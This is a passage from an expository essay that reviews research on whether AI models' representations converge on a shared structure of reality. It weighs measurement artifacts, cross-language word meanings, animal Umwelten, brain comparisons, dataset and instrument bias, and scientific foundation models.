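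Koepke and colleagues tested this agreement with more candidate items. The neighbour score between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but fewer than one neighbour in ten matched for the typical item. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement, so larger collections don't reduce every score this sharply.

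The picture–text score did remain stable when k was kept at 1 percent of the collection. That is about 10 items out of 1,024, but 150,000 out of 15 million. Two models could agree on many of the 150,000 pictures nearest to a picture of a car mostly because both place pictures of cars together. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhoods in Gröger and colleagues' study were also coarse categories.

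Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues found. They do not when their ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. On those tests, the old trend line predicted the models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing the average would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). On two measures closer to predicting text, the line still had some predictive value (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). Koepke and colleagues tried several sizes of DINOv2 but no better vision models, so agreement might rise again if both kinds of model improved together.

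To test whether captions leave out too much, as Huh and colleagues' proposed limit would suggest, Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe pictures in up to 500 words. Agreement rose with longer descriptions but levelled off after 100 to 250 words. Measured by the full ordering of distances between pictures, agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 percent of that between two vision models. Measured by CKA, which gives most weight to a few large patterns, it was 83 to 92 percent.

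Koepke and colleagues interpret this as a shared coarse structure with different fine detail, much as different species perceive the same surroundings differently. But in their results, agreement between vision and language models within single categories, such as one breed of dog, was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement between vision models. This is about the same as between categories, so the mismatch may not lie only in the finest distinctions.

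Bangachev and colleagues propose that models share a table of attributes but weight the attributes differently. If so, the models should still agree on coarse comparisons of similarity. Suppose a cat shares six attributes with a kitten, four with a dog and one with a truck, and each shared attribute adds between 0.5 and 2 to the similarity, depending on the model. The kitten then scores between 3 and 12, the dog between 2 and 8, and the truck between 0.5 and 2. The truck is never closer to the cat than the kitten is, but in some models the dog may be.

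Their account also includes noise from limited data. They found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as is the standard error of a PMI estimate. Subtracting each model's average vector increased agreement, which suggests that some differences between models are removable quirks of training.

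Bangachev and colleagues doubt that wider models look more alike only by chance. With more dimensions, a model can keep its attributes more separate, so the similarities it computes may be more accurate. This is a plausible alternative to Gröger and colleagues' explanation of the width effect, which assumed random entries. It is a weaker objection to their correction, because the permutation test shuffles real vectors and preserves each model's structure.

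### Four explanations for the same agreement

Suppose that corrected scores show real agreement between models. The world could be responsible, since all the data ultimately came from it. But two models trained on different newspapers would also agree that snow goes with the desert town, because both newspapers reported the freak snowfall. Several causes can produce agreement, and each calls for a different test:

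| Possible cause | How it produces agreement | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Wide vectors and many layers raise scores | Shuffle the pairs and repeat the analysis |
| Training | Similar objectives or starting networks give vectors similar shapes | Keep the data and change the training |
| Human data | People select and group things in similar ways when they write and take photographs | Keep the world and change who describes it |
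| The world | The same things occur together wherever anyone looks | Keep the describers' habits and change the world |

Chance can't account for most of the agreement between neighbourhoods. The permutation test doesn't rule out other explanations, though, because shuffling breaks every link between a picture and its caption, including links that exist only because of how people write captions.

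Training probably accounts for some of the agreement. Ramidi and Scharp compare embedding methods to a program that turns documents, pictures and spreadsheets into ZIP files, which share a format whatever they contain. Popular training methods pull related items together and spread the rest over a sphere, which may make separately trained models easier to match. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP agreed less with language models after further training to classify images, so the training task matters. They also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and that available hardware favours certain designs.

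None of these experiments separates the influence of human data from that of the world itself. In the Wikipedia test, people chose the pictures for the articles and wrote the captions, so human choices shaped both. If the observed agreement had a probability of 0.8 given shared human habits and 0.9 given a shared world, observing it would multiply the odds in favour of the world by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

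Ramidi and Scharp suggest simulating a world with known factors and producing pictures, sounds and text from it. With simulated weather reporters, a researcher could change the reporters' habits and the weather separately. Landau and Keren would also want to know how models use their vectors in tasks, because comparing kernels does not solve the disjunction problem.

### Five theses and a dragon

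People who argue about the platonic hypothesis often have different claims in mind. Ramidi and Scharp distinguish five:

- **Representational alignment:** embeddings of different languages and kinds of data share a common structure.
- **Convergent alignment:** this common structure is growing.
- **Alignment accuracy:** it represents the world accurately.
- **Increasing accuracy:** its accuracy is improving.
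- **The platonic hypothesis:** it represents the fundamental structure of reality.

All the other claims depend on representational alignment, the only one Ramidi and Scharp defend. The platonic hypothesis also requires accuracy, but doesn't require agreement or accuracy to increase. A common structure could be accurate without being fundamental, or could grow without becoming more accurate.

The list helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. Gröger and colleagues found that, after correction, CKA no longer rose systematically with model size, which counts against convergent alignment. Koepke and colleagues also used corrected scores and found considerable agreement by the same measure, which supports representational alignment. Neither team compared the vectors with anything outside the models, so neither result is evidence about accuracy.

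Dragons are Ramidi and Scharp's main example of alignment without accuracy. English and Portuguese embeddings both place dragons close to serpents and monsters, and so do embeddings of pictures. Much of what people write and draw doesn't record anything anyone observed, so Huh and colleagues' argument about observed events doesn't obviously apply to it.

Huh and colleagues could answer that their argument doesn't require dragons to exist, because they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, even one with no physical meaning. A story about a dragon then counts as an event, and the common structure describes which things occur together in stories and pictures. The mathematics still holds under this reading, but the hypothesis is much less exciting, because agreement between models would no longer be evidence about anything beyond human culture.

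In some respects, Ramidi and Scharp may attack a stronger claim than Huh and colleagues make. They infer from the allegory of the cave that the platonic representation hypothesis is about the fundamental level of reality. But Huh and colleagues define the platonic representation as a model of the joint distribution of events that generate the data. That distribution could include house prices and football results, which few people would consider fundamental.

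Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is causal. Mountains, trails and tents occur together on hiking trips, and therefore in hikers' experience. When people describe or photograph their trips, they produce words and pixels that occur together in similar patterns, which the embeddings record. This explains the dragons too, because writers and illustrators know the same stories. But the explanation involves both the world and the people who experience it, so it doesn't establish how much of the common structure comes from each. For example, a species that never went hiking might still find that trails lead up mountains, but would have no reason to associate either with tents.

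*Reality and Practice*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, assigns a larger role to people. It accepts that models are converging and that kernels are a good way to measure this, but argues that nothing in the mathematics requires a platonic reality. Kernels contain only relations, and models converge on a statistic about what occurs together in the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later work, the paper treats a category as a useful summary of things that resemble one another without all sharing a single feature. On this view, models converge on a system of use, a snapshot of how people currently talk and act.

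If this reading is right and the common structure is a snapshot of human practice, it should change when the practice does, even where the world stays the same. In embeddings of American text from different decades, adjectives such as "hysterical" did move away from words for women. The positions of cities should be much more stable, because Toronto stays where it is however people write about it. *Reality and Practice* can allow for this, since it describes human practice as subject to physical constraints. But then the constraints explain part of the agreement, and they may explain most of it for a vector that encodes latitude.

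Huh and colleagues make a similar concession about bias. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less but reflect them more accurately. They expect models to converge on an accurate model of reality only if the training data are a sufficiently complete and diverse set of measurements. Without weather records in its training data, even a fully converged model could still associate the desert town with snow.

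## Comparisons across languages, species and instruments

Two models trained on different newspapers may learn similar embeddings because similar people wrote the newspapers. Researchers can test how much of the similarity depends on those people by changing the observer, comparing speakers of different languages, people with other animals, or eyes with telescopes. Features that stay the same across observers are candidates for objective structure, and the rest may reflect human framing.

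Observers can agree and still be wrong. Most people see the Moon as larger near the horizon than overhead, although photographs show no such difference. Asking more people, in more languages, would not reveal the error. Observers can also differ while each is accurate. In *Languages support efficient communication about the environment* (2016), Regier, Carstensen and Kemp found that languages of colder climates are more likely to have separate words for ice and snow. Someone in the tropics who uses one word for both isn't wrong about either, and the difference between the languages reflects temperature, which anyone can measure.

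Agreement between observers is therefore most informative when they differ in whatever might have led them to the same error. If they disagree, that shows little until someone finds the cause.

### Word meanings in 41 languages

If words simply label kinds of thing that everyone can see, words for common animals, plants and tools should have much the same neighbours in every language. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) tested this in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, using static embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia to compare 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages.

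The alignment score compares a word's similarities to its neighbours with its translation's similarities to the translated neighbours. For example, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 with "colourful", 0.53 with "love" and 0.51 with "delicate". The French translations of these words have similarities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 with "beau". The score is the correlation between the two lists, which is about 0.16 for these three pairs alone. The full calculation uses the 100 nearest neighbours, repeats the comparison starting from the French word, and averages the two results.

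| Words compared | Alignment |
|---|---|
| The best-aligned words (mostly number, time and close kin) | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| "Food" | 0.42 |
| "Dog" | 0.37 |
| "Water" | 0.28 |
| "Feather" and "branch" | 0.12 |
| English compared with English from a different collection of text | 0.53 on average |

The last row shows how much disagreement the method produces even within one language. Compared with 0.53, "dog" aligns fairly well, but "feather" aligns poorly, and concrete words aligned no better overall than abstract ones.

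The best-aligned words include some of the clearest human inventions. Ten is twice five for any observer, but counting in tens is a convention, like the twelve-month calendar. Societies that adopt the same system also adopt the same relations among its words. The Danish word for 70, "halvfjerds", follows a different system and comes from "three and a half twenties". Irregular words like this align slightly less well with other languages' number words than regular Danish number words do. Seventy is the same quantity everywhere, so the difference comes from the language.

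Thompson and colleagues also compared the languages with records of 92 non-linguistic customs in the societies that speak them. Languages of more similar cultures had better-aligned meanings, even after allowing for geographic distance and shared linguistic ancestry. Culture, history and geography together accounted for 36 percent of the variation in alignment between languages. The link with culture was strongest for food and drink, and was not significant for emotion or motion.

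This is good evidence that the mismatches aren't just noise, since noise wouldn't follow cultural similarity. It doesn't show that every mismatch is framing, because people who farm different animals have different facts to report about them. The sample is also narrower than "41 languages" suggests, because the word list comes from a database of northern Eurasian languages. And the measure is rough, since its correlation with people's ratings of how well words translate between Dutch and English was only 0.33.

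### Within and between topics

In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) compared more words in 35 languages. They sorted the words into clusters, such as astronomy and religion, and measured how well the distances between words matched across languages. The distances matched better within clusters than between them. For example, the distance between "earth" and "sun" tends to vary less across languages than the distance from either word to "deity".

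On Wikipedia, with ten clusters, the correlation was on average 0.038 higher within clusters than between them. This gap is small given the contrast in the paper's title, although it grew with more clusters. Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared vision and language models, which agreed more about neighbours than about the overall layout.

Translation could cause some of the mismatch, so Lewis and colleagues repeated the analysis on 38,500 essays that learners of English wrote for a language test. The gap in these essays was 0.058. Essays by people with the same native language were also more alike than essays by people with different ones, and this difference was smaller but still present among essays with high marks. They call this pattern a semantic accent. The language itself need not be the cause, however, since people who share a native language often also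 share schools, food and weather.

Unlike Thompson and colleagues, Lewis and colleagues found that concrete words vary less across languages than abstract ones. They attribute the disagreement partly to the choice of words and partly to Thompson and colleagues' comparing each word only with its 100 nearest neighbours. When they repeated the earlier analysis, they found a small effect of concreteness, which grew as they added more words and more distant pairs. Whether a word like "dog" looks universal therefore depends partly on which other words researchers compare it with.

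Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, used this dependence to look for what languages share most. They described about a thousand concepts in 53 languages by their closeness to 13 groups of words, which stand for things that human brains are known to process in particular ways, including colour, taste, touch, number, emotion and social life. With this method, the average correlation between two languages was about 0.56. It was about 0.40 when they compared each concept with the whole vocabulary, and 0.32 when they used only its 100 nearest neighbours.

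Averaging words into 13 groups would smooth out some noise whatever the groups were, so Fu and colleagues also tried 10,000 random groupings. Only about one in 200 did as well as theirs. The shared structure is therefore real, but it seems to be organised around human senses and concerns. It appears across languages because their speakers all have human brains. Fu and colleagues also report that climate explains some of the differences between languages that culture, distance and ancestry do not, so here too variation between observers may carry information about the world.

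### Models with an accent

When a model learns two languages, the second may affect its vectors for the first. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports on models trained on English and one of eight other languages. The models saw the same English documents but placed English concepts differently depending on the other language. The difference remained after the researchers fitted a transformation to align the models' vector spaces and tested it on concepts not used in the fitting. It was largest in the middle layers and was present from the first saved checkpoint.

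This looks like the semantic accent in the learners' essays, but schools and weather can't explain it here because a model experiences neither. Culture may not explain all of it either. *Double Trouble* lists differences in word meaning and co-occurrence as possible causes, along with competition between the two languages for the model's limited parameters. That competition could produce an accent when English is mixed with any second source of text.

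Engineers often try to remove such differences so that a model can use what it learned in one language when working in another. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) describes a need to balance this transfer against cultural erasure. A model should give the same boiling point for water at sea level in every language, but the number it gives for calling an ambulance should be 112 for someone in Finland and 911 for someone in Canada. Giving both people the same number would make the model more consistent across observers but less accurate.

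Models may also agree because they learned from the same translators. *Semantic convergence in culturally loaded text translation by Large Language Models* compares several models' English translations of the *Four Books*, the classic Confucian texts. For 20 central concepts, the average similarity between the models' translations ranged from 0.734 to 0.802. *Rén*, often translated as "benevolence", was among the highest, and according to the study, such concepts have established English equivalents. Models that translate it as "benevolence" may be repeating a convention, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the Confucian writers meant.

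### The Umwelt of an animal or a model

Speakers of all these languages have similar eyes, hands and needs. Other species differ from them much more. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll developed the idea of an animal's *Umwelt*, which includes both what the animal perceives and what it can do. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a plant until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin. It then drops and uses warmth and touch to find a place to feed. The mammal's colour is not part of the tick's Umwelt.

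Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, apply the idea to neural networks. They propose that the constraints on a system determine what it represents. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, while a network's include its architecture, training data and objective. Under this hypothesis, two systems represent things alike to the extent that their constraints overlap, so Bosch and colleagues expect partial agreement, with some systems sharing some representations.

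They contrast this with universality, the view that all sufficiently capable systems approach the same best representation. If that were true, they argue, differences between systems would be haphazard errors. But the differences among animals are systematic and useful. Bees can't see red, but they can see ultraviolet light, which lets them see patterns on flowers that people miss. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while people have three for colour. Sharper senses aren't always better, because processing everything we see as finely as the centre of our gaze would require a brain about ten times larger.

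These examples are strong evidence against the claim that every capable system ends up with the same representation. They are weaker evidence against the view of Huh and colleagues, who expect convergence only among systems with sufficiently rich and diverse data. A bee, for example, has no data about red light. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a larger brain and more data still wouldn't represent the world as people do, because its body and goals would differ. That may well be right, but nobody has tested it.

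The bee's view could also be accurate. The ultraviolet patterns are on the petals, and a suitable camera records them. In this sense, an animal's Umwelt is a selection from what is there. Bosch and colleagues prefer to judge a representation by its usefulness to the animal rather than by whether it matches reality. But the patterns are useful to the bee only because they lead to nectar, so usefulness can't be wholly separate from accuracy.

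The hypothesis may explain too much, because one can always look afterwards for a shared constraint when two systems agree and an unshared one when they differ. The physical world also constrains everything that lives in it. Bosch and colleagues allow that sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. They would attribute this to overlapping constraints, while a believer in universality would attribute it to the solid objects themselves, and both could be right.

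Their proposal can be tested if researchers specify the constraints in advance. The networks in most comparisons share what Bosch and colleagues call a human-centric Umwelt, because people took the pictures, named the categories and chose the tasks. Training networks on echoes or smells, with goals suited to other animals, would show whether the agreement extends beyond these human choices.

### Brains compared with brains and models

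Recent brain studies find a good deal of shared structure. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain scans of eight people who each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. They turned each person's brain responses into a separate embedding, using only the assumption that a person's responses to repeated viewings of the same picture should match.

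They then tried to translate between people without giving the program any information about which responses belonged to the same picture. The program grouped each person's responses into clusters, matched the clusters by their similarities, and searched for the rotation that best fitted one space to the other, without stretching or bending either. To test the result, the researchers took one person's response to a picture and ranked another person's responses to 515 pictures by how close they were to it. The correct picture came first 78 percent of the time, and its average rank was 2.7, compared with 258 for guessing.

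That is striking, because the two people had seen none of the same pictures during training. But all eight have human visual systems, and all the pictures came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so the Umwelt hypothesis predicts this result as readily as universality does. A comparison across species is more informative. Ramidi and Scharp describe a 2014 study by Cichy and colleagues, in which patterns of activity in human brains resembled those in macaques looking at the same 92 pictures of objects. The resemblance appeared within about a seventh of a second. This study shows that some of the structure isn't peculiar to people, though macaques are close relatives with eyes much like ours.

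*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies that compare brains with language models. Most fit a linear map from a model's vectors to a person's brain activity during the same story or picture, then measure how well the map predicts new activity. If models and brains are both approaching an accurate picture of reality, larger and better models should predict brain activity better, and several studies found that they do.

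In one of the reviewed studies, however, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size. Larger models have longer vectors, which can raise the score even without any learning, as they do for CKA. When the researchers corrected for this, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. In another reviewed study, models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched brains nearly as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the evidence favours convergence, but they accept that scale alone doesn't explain it.

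Even a perfect match between a model's embeddings and human brains wouldn't show whether the embeddings reflect the structure of the world or the way humans frame it, because a model trained on human writing should resemble humans.

### Cameras, microphones and photographers

Engineers design most cameras and microphones for human users, so recordings can reflect a human perspective even though the instruments have no culture. Ramidi and Scharp point out that lenses imitate the focus people like and that image compression discards detail people don't notice. The JPEG format, for example, usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, because human eyes are less sensitive to fine differences in colour.

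Sound recordings also reflect the range of human hearing. A digital recording can contain frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so the standard rate of 44,100 samples a second captures frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, a little above the limit of human hearing. Many pipistrelle bats call at about 45,000 hertz, so an ordinary recording of a garden at dusk leaves out their calls. A model trained on a million hours of such recordings would have no data on those calls. Microphones that can record them exist, so the limit comes from what people wanted to hear.

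Photographs also reflect the photographer's choices. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a program to tell which of 12 well-known image collections a picture came from. If each collection were a fair sample of the visible world, the program could only guess, and would be right 8 percent of the time. It was right 39 percent of the time. Liu and He repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with three much larger and more varied collections. A modern network was right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing and about 45 percent for people.

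The three collections show the same planet, so whatever distinguishes them comes from how people gathered, selected or processed the pictures. But the test can detect only habits that differ between collections. If every photographer holds the camera at eye level, that habit doesn't help to tell the collections apart, and the eye-level view looks like a feature of the world.

Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Murugaboopathy and colleagues that compared satellite images of neighbourhoods with a language model's descriptions of the same neighbourhoods. After the researchers fitted the two sets of vectors to each other, the typical cosine between matching items was about 0.60. Images and text together also predicted poverty better (R² of about 0.77) than images alone (about 0.63). The text and images therefore overlap, but the descriptions also contain information that the images lack.

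### Models of molecules and galaxies

Scientific measurements are less tied to human senses than photographs are. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of letters, others as a network of bonds or as atoms in space. Their representations were nevertheless very similar, and among models that predict the forces between atoms, the representations became more alike as the predictions improved.

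That is better evidence for objective structure than agreement about captions, because improvement here means closer agreement with physics calculations. But nearly all the models also agreed when they failed, producing similar, low-information representations of structures very unlike their training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models don't yet encode truly universal structure.

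In astronomy, *The Platonic Universe* (Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison, testing whether foundation models, large models trained for general use, represent galaxies in similar ways. It uses images and spectra from several telescopes, including infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope. These record light that human editorial choices did not affect. Agreement between models, measured by shared nearest neighbours, generally rose with model size.

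Human choices still shape these data. Chemists study molecules that are useful or easy to make, so their databases contain far more possible medicines than a random sample of molecules would. Many of the "measurements" are calculations that use a common approximation. Silicon's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, is about 1.1 electronvolts, but a popular approximation called PBE gives roughly 0.6. Models trained on separate PBE databases could all agree on 0.6, and only a laboratory measurement would reveal the error.

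Astronomical catalogues can also misrepresent how common things are. Suppose two kinds of galaxy are equally common, but one gives off four times as much light. Apparent brightness falls with the square of the distance, so a telescope can detect the brighter kind twice as far away, in a volume 2³ = 8 times as large. A catalogue would then contain eight times as many of them. Astronomers can correct for this by dividing by eight, and astronomers on another planet would do the same, because the correction follows from how light spreads. Text has a similar bias, since people mention black sheep more often than white ones, but no known law gives the correction for what newspaper editors choose to print.

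Other choices are harder to correct. Telescopes can take detailed spectra of only some of the objects they can photograph, so astronomers choose the ones that suit their questions. They also decide which wavelengths to record and what to remove as noise. These choices limit which facts a model can learn, but they needn't make those facts less true. The same applies to the human sense of smell. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which a program predicted from chemical features alone whether people would call a smell "citrus" or "woody", with an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8. Human descriptions of smell therefore follow chemistry to some extent.

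### An observer from elsewhere

Every comparison so far involves life on Earth or instruments that people built. Ramidi and Scharp ask whether an intelligence from another planet, with different senses and surroundings, would arrive at embeddings that align with ours. Structure that all observers on Earth share might still depend on Earth's gravity, air and sunlight.

A successful match would be unusually good evidence, because such an observer would share so few of our sources of error. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the alien's embeddings might be wrong, ours might be wrong, or both might accurately describe different surroundings. An observer from the dark ocean of an icy moon could have excellent representations of pressure and salt but nothing that corresponds to "sunrise". It would also be hard to know which items to compare. Jha and colleagues translated between embeddings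 without a dictionary, but their models had learned from similar kinds of text.

People have had to guess what they would have in common with such an observer. In 1972, NASA attached a plaque to the Pioneer 10 spacecraft in case anyone found it. The plaque's designers based their unit of length on radiation that hydrogen atoms emit, on the reasonable assumption that hydrogen is the same everywhere. They also drew an arrow to show the spacecraft's path. The art historian Ernst Gombrich objected that an arrow indicates direction only to someone whose ancestors hunted with bows.
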